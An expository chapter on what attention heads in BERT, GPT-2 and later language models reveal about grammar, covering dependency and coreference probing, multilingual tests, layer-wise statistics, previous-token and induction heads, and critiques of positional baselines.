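Clark and colleagues wanted to know what BERT had learned about language, whereas most of the 2019 debate was about explaining decisions. They knew of Jain and Wallace's objections, but considered a head that matches a grammatical relation an important finding "even if that head is not always used" for a later task. They therefore compared BERT's attention maps with sentences that linguists had analysed.

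### Treating a head as a classifier

In the linguists' analysis, a sentence is a set of dependency relations. Every word except the root depends on exactly one other word, its parent, and each relation has a label. In "A kid is playing in the garden", the root is "playing". "A" depends on "kid" as its determiner, "kid" depends on "playing" as its subject, and "garden" depends on "in" as the object of the preposition. Linguists usually call the parent the "head", but "parent" avoids confusion with attention heads.

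Grammatical relations hold between whole words, but BERT splits some words into several tokens. This affected about 8% of the words in Clark and colleagues' data, which came from the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank. They summed the weights on a split word's tokens to get the attention to that word, and averaged the weights from its tokens to get the attention from it. For example, if BERT splits "trashcan" into "trash" and "can", and "the" has weights of 0.3 and 0.2 on the two tokens, its weight on the whole word is 0.5. If "trash" has a weight of 0.6 on "the" and "can" has 0.2, the weight of "trashcan" on "the" is 0.4. Averaging is necessary for attention from a split word because each token's weights sum to one, so adding them would give "trashcan" a total of two.

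The head's prediction for word i is then the other word with the most attention:

f(i) = argmax αᵢⱼ over all words j ≠ i

This classifier needs no training. Clark and colleagues ignored [CLS] and [SEP] when they looked for the largest weight, which made little difference for most heads. They tested every head in both directions, from dependent to parent and from parent to dependent. For every relation they report except the object of a preposition, attention from the dependent worked better, probably because a word has only one parent but can have several dependents.

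### Which relations the best heads find

Many grammatical relations are easy to guess from position. For example, an English determiner often comes directly before its noun. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with the best rule of the form "always choose the word k places to the right (or left)". The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the best head and the best positional rule.

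The last column follows from the other two. The next word is the right parent for 51.7% of determiners. Even if head 8-11 is correct for all of these, it must also be correct for 42.6 of the remaining 48.3 percentage points to reach 94.3%, so it finds at least 88% of the parents in other positions.

| Relation | Best head | Accuracy | Positional rule | Minimum accuracy where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
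| Determiner | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 | 88 |
| Direct object | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 | 78 |
| Passive auxiliary ("was" in "was sold") | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 | 71 |
| Object of a preposition | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 | 64 |
| Verb particle ("up" in "give up") | 6-7 | 99.1 | 91.4 | 90 |
| Subject | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 | 24 |
| Adjective modifying a noun | 4-10 | 75.6 | 68.3 | 23 |
| Noun modifying a noun | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 1 |
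| All relations | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 11 |

The results for determiners and direct objects are impressive. The result for noun modifiers, such as "stock" in "stock market", is no evidence of grammar, since a head that always attends to the next word would do as well. For verb particles, head 6-7 is only 7.7 points more accurate than the positional rule, but this difference understates the result, because the rule fails so rarely that the head must be right on nearly all of the exceptions.

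No single head does well on all relations combined. The best one, 7-6, reaches 34.5% accuracy, against 26.3% for always choosing the next word. Clark and colleagues published results for the ten most common relations and five others on which heads do well. They cautioned that on many relations, BERT's heads only slightly beat a rule based only on word position.

Choosing the best head for each relation also favours BERT. With 144 heads and two directions, there are 288 chances to find a good match. If each of 288 independent classifiers had a true accuracy of 50% on a relation with 1,000 examples, the best would score about 54.5% by luck. Selection by luck can't explain a lead of 40 points, but it could explain a lead of a few points, especially on a rare relation.

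A more serious weakness is that the baseline, a fixed position, is crude. "Choose the nearest verb to the left" would find the parent of most English direct objects, and "choose the nearest noun to the right" would find the parent of most determiners. Clark and colleagues didn't test such rules. Their results show that some heads respond to more than position, but a combination of position and word class might explain the results. Phrases like "the garden wall", where the determiner belongs to "wall", not the nearer noun "garden", would help to show whether a head follows the grammatical relation or the simpler rule.

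The accuracies are also a kind of recall. They measure how often a direct object attends most to its verb, but not how often subjects and other words attend to the same verb. A head in which every noun attended to the nearest verb could score well on objects without distinguishing them from subjects. In head 8-10, most words that aren't nouns attend to [SEP], so the head is at least somewhat selective.

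Clark and colleagues adjusted the scoring for possessives. In "the kid's garden", the treebank treats "kid" as the dependent of "garden", while head 7-6 links "garden" with the "'s". They counted this link as correct, which gave the head an accuracy of 80.5%, against 47.7% for the best positional rule. They took the disagreement with the treebank as a sign that BERT had arrived at its own version of the relation without copying a human convention. That is reasonable, but a scoring rule chosen after seeing what a head does will usually overstate how well the head follows the relation.

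### Coreference

Coreference links can span several sentences, so position is less useful for predicting them. Clark and colleagues used documents from the CoNLL-2012 dataset, in which annotators had marked expressions that refer to the same thing. For each expression whose referent had already been mentioned, they checked whether its main word attended most to the main word of an earlier mention.

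Head 5-4 chose a correct mention 65% of the time, compared with 27% for always choosing the nearest mention and 52% for choosing the nearest one with the same main word. A rule-based system reached 69%. It looks first for an identical expression, then for the same main word, then for agreement in number, gender and person, and otherwise takes the nearest mention. Clark and colleagues also cite 83% for a neural system trained for the task, though it worked on full documents and identified mentions differently.

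The head outperformed main-word matching by the widest margin on noun phrases that are neither names nor pronouns, with 58% against 40%. Clark and colleagues suggest that the head can match synonyms, which would let it link "the kid" with "the child".

The task was easier than full coreference resolution because the researchers cut the documents to 128 tokens, which removed the most distant mentions, and tested only expressions known to have an earlier mention. A complete system also has to recognize when an expression refers to something not yet mentioned.

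### Combining all 144 heads

Since different heads match different relations, Clark and colleagues also measured how much grammar the heads contain together. They trained two probing classifiers to find each word's parent while keeping BERT fixed. In the simpler one, the probability that word i is the parent of word j is

p(i | j) ∝ exp(Σₖ (wₖ αᵏᵢⱼ + uₖ αᵏⱼᵢ))

Here αᵏᵢⱼ is the attention from word i to word j in head k, and ∝ means that the expression is normalized over all candidate parents, which makes it a softmax. The classifier has only 288 parameters, the weights wₖ and uₖ for each head and direction, which are learned from annotated sentences.

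It has to use the same weights for every pair of words, although head 8-11 is very useful for "the" and much less so for "playing". The other classifier adjusts the weights to the words:

p(i | j) ∝ exp(Σₖ (Wₖ · (vᵢ ⊕ vⱼ) αᵏᵢⱼ + Uₖ · (vᵢ ⊕ vⱼ) αᵏⱼᵢ))

The vectors vᵢ and vⱼ are ready-made GloVe word vectors, and ⊕ joins them end to end. The dot product Wₖ · (vᵢ ⊕ vⱼ) sets how much head k counts for this pair of words. For "the" and "cat", the classifier can learn to rely mostly on head 8-11.

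The table gives the unlabeled attachment score (UAS), the percentage of words for which a method finds the correct parent, regardless of the relation's label.

| Method | UAS |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the next word | 26 |
| Attention and word vectors, BERT with random weights | 30 |
| Word vectors and distance, no attention | 58 |
| Attention alone | 61 |
| Attention and word vectors | 77 |
| Structural probe on BERT's vectors | 80 (direction ignored) |

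For the version with random weights, Clark and colleagues kept BERT's trained word and position vectors and randomized everything else. Its score of 30 shows that the classifier can't learn to parse from word vectors and meaningless attention maps. The small network that used words and distances is a stronger baseline. It scored 58 without any attention, so the 19 points between 58 and 77 are a better estimate of what attention contributes than the 47 points between 30 and 77.

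The structural probe, a method by Hewitt and Manning, predicts grammatical structure from BERT's word vectors. Because its score is close to the attention classifier's 77, Clark and colleagues suggested that the vectors contain little grammatical information that the attention maps lack. They also noted that the two scores are not directly comparable, because the structural probe uses one layer at a time, ignores the direction of each link, and learns distances between words in the grammatical tree instead of each word's parent. The attention classifier draws on all 12 layers, so comparing the scores reveals little about where BERT stores grammatical information.

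### Specialist heads but no generalist

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, repeated the test on other text and larger models. They used an English treebank of news and Wikipedia sentences, and the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, each with 24 layers of 16 heads. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was trained longer on more data, and it does better on many language tasks.

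Htut and colleagues extracted relations in two ways. The maximum-weight method links each word to the one it attends to most, as Clark and colleagues did, but counts a link as correct in either direction. The resulting links may not form a tree. For example, "kid" and "playing" could each attend most to the other, which would cut both off from the rest of the sentence. The spanning-tree method avoids this by choosing, from the trees that join all the words, the one whose links have the largest total attention weight. Htut and colleagues gave this method the correct root of each sentence.

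The table gives the best head's accuracy, in percent, under the maximum-weight method, with the best positional rule and an untrained BERT for comparison.

| Relation | BERT | BERT trained on MNLI | RoBERTa | Positional rule | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 96.3 | 95.3 | 74.4 | 56.7 | 12.6 |
| Direct object | 86.4 | 83.0 | 69.3 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Subject | 60.7 | 59.5 | 50.2 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
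| Adjective modifying a noun | 84.0 | 81.7 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
| Adverbial modifier | 62.6 | 59.7 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 11.8 |
| Adverbial clause | 26.6 | 34.5 | 23.2 | 10.2 | 13.3 |
| Clause as subject | 48.1 | 63.0 | 44.4 | 25.9 | 22.2 |

The results for BERT agree well with Clark and colleagues'. Determiners and direct objects again stand out, while heads barely beat the positional rule on adjectives and adverbial modifiers. RoBERTa's heads matched the relations less well than BERT's, so a more capable model needn't have heads that are easier to interpret. But the models' ranking depends on the method, since RoBERTa did better than the BERT models under the spanning-tree method on the four relations that Htut and colleagues compared.

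The complete trees were poor. Those from the best heads usually beat a tree that links each word to the next one, but only slightly, even though the spanning-tree method was given the root. Htut and colleagues concluded that BERT has specialist heads for some relations but no generalist head that parses whole sentences. The score of 77 is compatible with this conclusion because it came from a trained classifier that combined all the heads and was also given the words.

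Further training on MNLI changed little. Accuracy on most of the common relations fell by a few points at most, and the larger gains were on clauses. Accuracy on clauses as subjects rose from 48.1% to 63.0%, but all the accuracies for this relation are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the test contained only 27 such clauses and that the increase came from four of them. Training on CoLA, a dataset of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, also made little difference.

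BERT could label sentence pairs only after training on MNLI, but the heads that best followed grammatical relations looked nearly the same before and after. The grammatical patterns in an attention map therefore explain little about how the model arrives at "entailment" or "contradiction".

### Do the same patterns appear when BERT is retrained?

All the BERT results so far come from models that Google trained and released. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained BERT three times from different random starting values. They took the best head for each relation and computed the overall share of parents that these heads found. This score rose abruptly at about the same point in every run, so specialist heads are not an accident of one training run. Soon after the rise, the models became better at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. However,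 models with higher head scores were not generally better at grammar.

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, observed a similar sudden rise in GPT-2 and Pythia, another family of next-word predictors. Since these models attend only from later words to earlier ones, the researchers used the single weight between each pair of words.

In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) investigated what makes heads specialize by training small GPT-2 models on ordinary English and on altered versions of it. With ordinary English, a few heads, mostly in layers 3 and 4, accounted for most of the attention to function words such as "the" and "in". When the researchers kept the positions of the function words but shuffled which function word appeared in each one, attention to them was spread over many heads.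 The specialization thus depended on function words being reliable clues to the structure around them.

### Languages with other word orders

English is convenient for these tests because its word order is fairly rigid. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 studies of grammar in transformers and found that 69% tested only English. About 30% of the individual results concerned BERT.

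Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, tested multilingual BERT, a version trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, on the same 1,000 sentences in each of 18 languages. For every pair of words, they multiplied the attention in one direction by the attention in the other, then applied the spanning-tree method. The baseline linked each word to its neighbours. The table gives the percentage of correct links, ignoring direction, for seven of the languages.

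| Language | Neighbouring words | Best head | Best head after training on parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36 | 47 | 71 |
| German | 36 | 49 | 76 |
| Czech | 40 | 53 | 78 |
| Korean | 55 | 64 | 64 |
| French | 40 | 41 | 45 |
| Japanese | 43 | 45 | 42 |
| Chinese | 41 | 42 | 38 |

Before any training on parsing, the best head beat the baseline in all 18 languages, but only by a point or two in several. Head 10-8 was the best in seven languages. For Japanese and Chinese, the researchers suspected that splitting text into single characters distorted the word-level maps, but they had no explanation for French.

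Subjects provide the best evidence that attention follows more than position. In English, 39% of subjects are in the most common position relative to the verb. In Hindi, the best positional rule finds only 10% of subjects, because the verb usually comes at the end and the object can stand between it and the subject. Head 3-9 linked subjects and verbs correctly 60% of the time in English and 52% in Hindi, which a head that only tracked position could not do. For objects, however, the best head varied considerably between languages.

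Ravishankar and colleagues then trained the model to parse, using annotated trees. The large improvements in English, German and Czech show that a single head can represent much of a sentence's structure if trained to do so. But they tested the attention maps on the same sentences they had used for training, so some of the improvement may come from memorizing the trees.

They also trained separate versions of BERT in which only one part could change. Training only the value matrices raised the English score to 64 and the German score to 72, about as much as training only the queries and keys, which raised them to 65 and 70. Queries and keys alone determine the attention weights within a layer, but the values affect the word vectors from which the next layer computes its own queries and keys.

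### Phrases instead of word pairs

Grammar can also describe a sentence as phrases nested inside one another. "In the garden" is a prepositional phrase that contains the noun phrase "the garden". In *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?*, Luo (2021) looked for such phrases in the heads of the smaller versions of BERT and RoBERTa.

The method assumes that neighbouring words in the same phrase distribute their attention similarly. For each pair of neighbours, Luo computed the distance dᵢ between their attention weights with the Jensen–Shannon measure. The method splits the sentence at the largest distance and repeats this within each part until only single words remain. Because English phrases tend to branch to the right, Luo first raised the distances near the beginning of the sentence:

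d̂ᵢ = dᵢ + 1.5 · mean(d) · (1 − (i − 1)/(m − 1))

where m is the number of gaps between words. BERT's best head had an F1 score of 39.47 for whole sentences, practically the same as the 39.46 of a tree that always branches to the right.

The adjustment makes this result hard to interpret. Suppose all four distances in a five-word sentence are 0.2, so that attention contains no information about phrases. The adjusted distances are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the method splits off the first word, then the second, and so on. This produces the tree that always branches to the right. A head with no information about phrases could therefore match the baseline.

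The results by phrase type are more informative. The best heads found 46.5% of noun phrases and 57.3% of prepositional phrases, compared with 24.9% and 42.4% for the right-branching tree, but slightly fewer verb phrases (68.8% against 71.8%). As with dependency relations, Luo chose the best head separately for each type and counted only how many real phrases it found.

Training on MNLI made the upper layers somewhat better at finding phrases on average, but the best overall score rose only to 39.66. The share of prepositional phrases found by the best head rose to 62.8%, while the share of noun phrases fell to 44.9%. Like Htut and colleagues, Luo found that training on inference left the grammatical patterns visible in attention largely unchanged.

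### Constructions and who did what to whom

Some grammatical patterns carry a meaning of their own. Liu and Wu (2026), in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, studied four of them, with 200 sentences each from British and American fiction:

- resultative: "She painted the wall red"
- caused motion: "He pushed the cart into the garage"
- ditransitive: "She gave him a book"
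- way construction: "He fought his way to the top"

For each head, Liu and Wu added up the attention that a word receives from all the other tokens. They then measured how well this total separates two constructions, a and b, with the Fisher discriminant ratio:

(meanₐ − mean_b)² / (varianceₐ + variance_b)

If objects received an average total attention of 1.5 in one construction and 1.0 in the other, with a variance of 0.25 in both, the ratio would be 0.5. A ratio near zero means this measure does not distinguish the two constructions. Attention to the object separated the constructions best, especially in layers 4 to 7, followed by attention to the verb. Attention to the subject and to [CLS] separated them poorly.

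Yet from layer 2 onwards, a simple classifier could recognize the construction from the vector of any of these words with more than 90% accuracy. The vectors of subjects and of [CLS] therefore contained information about the construction that the amount of attention they received did not show.

Liu and Wu interpret the attention results as sensitivity to abstract constructions, but the objects are also different words. In every way construction, the object is "way", so a head could treat these sentences differently because of that single word. Comparing them with sentences such as "He lost his way", which has the same object but isn't a way construction, would test this. The total attention a word receives also depends on sentence length, which Liu and Wu don't report controlling for.

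In *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2026) controlled the words more strictly by comparing sentences such as "the poet quoted the diplomat", "the diplomat quoted the poet" and "the diplomat was quoted by the poet". The first two use the same words and grammatical form but reverse who quoted whom, and the third describes the same event as the first in the passive. The overall vectors of BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon did not reflect who did what to whom, but some attention heads did, regardless of the grammatical form.

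### Newer language models

Head-level specialization also appears in some later models. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) replaced the outputs of individual heads in multilingual models and measured the effect on the next word. In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, a single head could have three to five times the average head's influence on the grammatical structure of the output. Influence was spread more evenly in mGPT, where no head reached twice the average.

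Attention maps may also miss some kinds of grammar. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) searched language models for the units that respond most strongly to grammatical contrasts. For agreement, as between "the kid" and "plays", most of these units were in the feed-forward networks, which attention maps don't show. Most were in the attention modules for links that often span longer distances, such as the one between "herself" and the person it refers to.

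## How does attention change with depth in GPT-2?

Vig and Belinkov compared all 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 layer by layer, whereas Clark and colleagues searched BERT for the best head for each grammatical relation. Vig and Belinkov found that attention reached furthest back in the deepest layers and matched grammatical relations best in the middle layers. The second result should be interpreted with caution, because the head with the best match overall simply attends to the previous token.

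Vig and Belinkov drew 100,000 sentences from 10,000 English Wikipedia articles, which were not part of GPT-2's training data. They searched all the sentences for striking examples and computed their statistics on 10,000 of them. They used the automatic parser spaCy to label parts of speech and dependency relations. When GPT-2 splits a word into several tokens, they gave each token the word's labels.

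Vig and Belinkov left out attention to the first token of each sentence, which receives 57% of all attention. In some heads it receives more than 97%, so the statistics for those heads are based on less than 3% of their attention.

### Three views of the weights

Before computing statistics, Vig and Belinkov looked at single sentences with an interactive tool that visualizes attention at three scales. The attention-head view prints the text twice, side by side, and draws a line from each token to the tokens it attends to, with heavier lines for larger weights. For head 4-11, nearly every line led to the previous token.

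The model view shows coarse differences between heads by displaying them all in a grid of thumbnails, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. Several heads in layer 0 attend to the current token, other heads attend to the first token, and a few heads in deeper layers show a small number of sharp lines between particular words.

The neuron view shows how an attention weight arises by displaying one token's query, another token's key and their entry-by-entry product. A reader can see which of the 64 entries raise the score. In head 8-6, which links the items of a list, some entries raised attention to other list items and another raised attention to the first token.

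### Five measures

Three of the measures are averages over pairs of tokens, weighted by attention. Let αᵢⱼ be the attention from token i to token j. The sums run over all sentences and all pairs with j ≤ i, since GPT-2 cannot attend to later tokens:

share of a part of speech = Σ αᵢⱼ tag(j) / Σ αᵢⱼ

dependency alignment = Σ αᵢⱼ dep(i, j) / Σ αᵢⱼ

mean distance = Σ αᵢⱼ (i − j) / Σ αᵢⱼ

Here tag(j) is 1 if token j has the given part of speech and 0 otherwise, and dep(i, j) is 1 if a dependency relation links tokens i and j in either direction and 0 otherwise. The first measure shows which kinds of words a head attends to most, the second how much of its attention is between grammatically linked tokens, and the third how far back it attends.

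Suppose a head has the following invented weights for "Yesterday the kid slept". Each row shows where one token's attention goes.

| | Yesterday | the | kid | slept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday | 1.0 | – | – | – |
| the | 0.7 | 0.3 | – | – |
| kid | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | – |
| slept | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Without the first column, the weights add up to 1.4. Dependency relations link "kid" with "the", "slept" with "kid", and "slept" with "Yesterday". The third link is excluded because it leads to the first token. The other two have weights of 0.4 and 0.3, so the alignment is 0.7 / 1.4 = 0.5. The only noun, "kid", receives 0.4 of the 1.4, a share of 0.29. The mean distance is 0.9 / 1.4, or 0.64 tokens.

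The fourth measure is entropy, which is high when a token spreads its attention widely. Vig and Belinkov removed the first token and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one. The weights for "slept" become 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, with an entropy of 1.01, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three tokens.

The fifth, variability, measures how much a head's weights depend on the text:

variability = Σ |αᵢⱼ − ᾱᵢⱼ| / (2 Σ αᵢⱼ)

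where ᾱᵢⱼ is the average weight between positions i and j over all sentences. A head with the same weights in every sentence scores 0. If each token gave all its attention to one position in half of the sentences and to another position in the other half, the head would score 0.5, and the score approaches 1 as the targets become more varied. Vig and Belinkov used only the first ten tokens of each sentence for this measure, to have enough data for every position.

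### Results by layer

Nouns received 43% of the attention in head 9-0, against a mean of 21% over all heads. For 13 of the 16 parts of speech, at least one head gave more than twice the mean share. Heads that favour the same part of speech tend to be at similar depths. The top five for determiners were all in the first four layers, and the top five for proper nouns were all in the last three. Vig and Belinkov suggest that recognizing names requires the broader context available in deeper layers. Determiners may be easy to pick out early because there are so few of them. A head could favour "the" and "a" as individual words, without representing anything like a grammatical category.

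Heads also differed in which parts of speech their attention came from, though less strongly. The ten heads with the largest share of attention from punctuation were all in the last six layers. Excluding attention to the first token affects this measure. In the lowest layers, tokens attend little to the first token, so each contributes a total weight near one, and the share from a part of speech is roughly its frequency in the text. In higher layers, a token that puts most of its attention on the first token contributes little to the share from its part of speech.

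Mean attention distance was greatest in the deepest layers, but it did not rise steadily. It was greater in layers 0 and 1 than in layers 2 to 4, probably because many heads in the first two layers spread attention over all the earlier tokens. Distance also varied a great deal between heads in the same layer, and the standard deviation across heads was 3.6 tokens.

Heads with more diffuse attention tended to attend to more distant tokens, with a correlation of 0.61 between entropy and distance across heads. However, a head that spread its attention evenly over a sentence of 28 tokens, about the average length, would have a mean distance of only about 7. Head 5-1 had the greatest distance, 14.2, but one of the lowest entropies, 0.41. It concentrates on single words in repeated phrases, which are often far apart.

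*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) also warns against treating entropy as a measure of distance. In the reasoning models it studied, tokens with high-entropy attention seemed to attend much further back than others. The difference shrank considerably when the comparison covered only the first 512 tokens of each response, because later tokens have more text before them, so their attention can both spread over more tokens and reach further back.

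### The previous-token head

Vig and Belinkov compared each layer's dependency alignment with the share of all token pairs that are in a dependency relation. A sentence of 28 words has 378 pairs of words and 27 dependency relations, so this baseline is about 7%. Because most grammatical relations are short, almost any head that attends mostly to nearby words will exceed it. In their corpus, two adjacent tokens were in a dependency relation 42% of the time, tokens five apart 7%, and tokens ten apart 2%.

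Head 4-11, which attends to the previous token, had the highest alignment with grammar of all 144 heads, 0.42, although Vig and Belinkov had expected heads that follow position to align poorly and had given this one as their example. Its variability was the lowest, 0.004, meaning that its weights barely changed from one sentence to another. Its alignment matches the 42% of adjacent tokens that are related, because a head that always attends to the previous token scores exactly that share. On "Yesterday the kid slept" such a head would score 1, since "kid" would attend to "the" and "slept" to "kid".

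A fairer baseline would use each head's own distances. Let w(d) be the share of a head's attention that goes d tokens back, and p(d) the share of token pairs at that distance that are in a dependency relation. Position alone then predicts an alignment of

Σ w(d) p(d)

where the sum runs over all distances. For head 4-11, nearly all the weight is at distance 1, so the prediction is about 0.42 and leaves nothing for grammar to explain. Now imagine a head that always looks five tokens back and has an alignment of 0.20. It would rank far below 4-11, yet it would find related words almost three times as often as position predicts. The positional rules that Clark and colleagues used for BERT guard against this error.

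Distance may also explain the differences between layers. Alignment was highest in layers 2 to 4 (the third to fifth of the twelve), which also had the shortest distances. Across heads, alignment and distance had a correlation of −0.73. The peak may therefore show only that these layers attend to nearby tokens, and the low alignment in the deepest layers may show only that they attend to distant ones. Vig and Belinkov noted the connection but did not correct for it. Alignment in layer 0 is low partly because one of its heads, which scored 0.04, attends mainly to the current token, and a token cannot be in a dependency relation with itself.

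Later work that does not rely on attention weights offers only limited support for the middle layers' role in syntax. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* found few units in the middle layers that respond to grammatical contrasts. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) reports that probing classifiers, too, recover grammatical relations less well as the words get further apart, and that the decline varies by relation.

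Head 4-11 probably has a different function. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the next token, "went". When "John" appears again, induction heads use that information to attend to "went". More generally, induction heads help continue repeated sequences. After A B … A, they attend to B, the token that followed A the first time.

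*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) classifies head 4-11 as a previous-token head and finds that its output weights overlap strongly with the key weights of induction heads, as this mechanism requires. Head 5-1 behaves like an induction head in that it prefers repeated phrases. If this account is right, the best grammatical match in GPT-2 is a side effect of a copying mechanism.

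### Sentences with the strongest attention

To find out what each head responds to, Vig and Belinkov ranked the 100,000 sentences by the head's largest attention weight in each. Head 10-10 linked acronyms to the names they stand for. In "Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA)", GPT-2 splits the acronym into "AM" and "SA", and "AM" attended to "Safety", which helps predict "SA". Head 11-2 linked a comma to the place name before it, as in "Marietta, Georgia", where the state comes next.

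Head 11-10 linked the end of a long noun phrase to its main noun. In "prospects of Anglo-American assistance in another war with Germany", "Germany" attended to "prospects", which helps the model predict the verb that follows. All three patterns suit a model trained to predict the next token.

The last pattern is grammatical, but dependency alignment doesn't count it, because "Germany" depends on "with" and has no direct relation to "prospects". So the measure can underrate a head that follows grammar, as well as overrate one that doesn't. Vig and Belinkov suggest that such specialized heads partly explain the low alignment in the deepest layers. But the examples are the most extreme of 100,000 sentences, and most heads responded to more than one kind of pattern, so the examples don't show how a head usually behaves.

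### One parser and one small model

Parser errors directly affect the alignment scores. They are probably more frequent for long or ambiguous links. In "She saw the kid with the telescope", for example, "with the telescope" could belong to "saw" or to "kid". If so, the errors lower alignment most in the deepest layers, where attention spans the longest distances. Clark and colleagues avoided this problem by using sentences that linguists had annotated. Vig and Belinkov also analysed single sentences, which limited how far back any head could attend, and took all the sentences from an encyclopedia.

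Their finding that deep layers attend over the longest distances has some support in much larger models. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) examined two Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters. Only a minority of heads were good at retrieving distant tokens, and nearly all of these were in the second half of the network. The early layers worked mostly with local context.

The depth at which long-range attention appears depends on the size of the model and on what the head does. Induction heads also look far back, but *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) found them in the last layer of small attention-only models, in the second-to-last layer of models with five or six full layers, and mostly in the first half of models with 24 or 40 layers.

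The order of the heads may be more stable than their depth. In Pythia 1B, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) identified a previous-token head, 3-5, one layer below an induction head, 4-4. GPT-2's heads 4-11 and 5-1 are in the same order, as they must be if 5-1 uses the output of 4-11.

*Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) measured the same attention-weighted distance in models that fill in masked text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Mean distance again varied widely between heads. In each layer, removing the quarter of heads with the longest distances harmed performance much more than removing the quarter with the shortest.

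Entropy changes with depth quite differently from model to model. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* reports that it falls steadily in OPT-1.3B, from 3.91 at layer 1 to 0.79 at layer 23. In Llama-3.2-1B it follows a W shape, with a low of 0.91 at layer 3 and a peak of 2.25 at layer 8. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) also found low entropy in layers 2 and 3 of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and again in layers 13, 14 and 16.

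*Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) reports that two Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly the same entropy in corresponding heads, and attributes this to their equal numbers of layers and heads. Llama-3.2-1B had a different pattern. The Qwen3 models also come from the same developer, so similar training could partly explain why their entropy matches.

Attention in newer models also declines steeply with distance, so analyses of them still need a positional baseline. The table shows, in percent, how much lower average attention is at each distance than at five tokens. It comes from the same study as the OPT figures.

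| Distance in tokens | GPT-2 (12 layers) | Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers) | OPT-1.3B (24 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52 | 45 | 38 |
| 20 | 76 | 67 | 58 |
| 50 | 90 | 85 | 79 |
| 80 | 92 | 90 | 82 |

The decline is slower in the deeper models, but depth may not be the cause, because the three models also differ in size and training. Most heads may still respond to content even if the average declines steeply. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) gives each head one score for following positions and another for following particular tokens. Vig and Belinkov used variability to make a similar distinction. In Llama-3.2-1B, following particular tokens was more common than following positions.

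### Patterns shared across models

Layer 4 of one model has no counterpart in a model with a different number of layers. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, got around this by combining the layers. They started from attention rollout, which averages the heads of each layer into one matrix A, adds the identity matrix I for the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together. For two layers, the product is

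(A₂ + I)(A₁ + I) = I + (A₁ + A₂) + A₂A₁

The first-order terms, which contain a single A, describe information that moves between tokens once, and the second-order term A₂A₁ describes information that moves twice. Liang and colleagues averaged the terms of each order separately, so first-order attention is the average of all the layers' attention maps.

They then took one model's first-order map of a text and searched another model's maps for the most similar one. Among Qwen2-1.5B, Gemma2-2B and Llama3.2-3B, the best match came from the same text 83% to 96% of the time. Among BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which learn by predicting hidden or replaced tokens, it did so 52% to 92% of the time. The similarity disappeared when the researchers perturbed the models' parameters, so it depends on what the models learned in training.

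Liang and colleagues also trained a parser that received only these maps. It found the correct parent for 62% to 64% of words with maps from the three next-word predictors, and for more than 80% with maps from the BERT-like models. With full attention rollout, it found only 44% to 54% for the next-word predictors. The researchers conclude that first-order attention contains grammatical knowledge. But a trained parser can also learn which distances are common between related words, and the comparison with rollout doesn't show how much of its score comes from that.

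Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, did control for position. They compared 67 open models, with up to 117 billion parameters, on 850 documents. For each document, they measured the average attention each token received over all heads and all attending tokens. They multiplied each attention weight by the size of the vector that the head passes on, although the weights alone gave similar results. Then they removed the part of the pattern that position could explain.

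On average, a model's profile of a document had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the other models' combined profile of the same document, but only 0.02 with their combined profile of a different document. The text therefore largely determines which tokens attract attention.

The models differed much more in how this attention was distributed over depth. Maiorca and colleagues summed the same weighted attention for each head and grouped the heads into ten bands by depth. Within one model, the profiles from two halves of the documents had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.82 between model families with the same architecture and only 0.37 between different architectures. We therefore can't expect Vig and Belinkov's layer numbers to apply to models with other architectures, even if those models attend to much the same words.

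The shared pattern doesn't depend on attention itself. Maiorca and colleagues measured how strongly each token influenced the outputs of Mamba models, which have no attention. This influence correlated with the shared attention profile at 0.42 to 0.47, compared with 0.50 for token influence in a small Qwen model.

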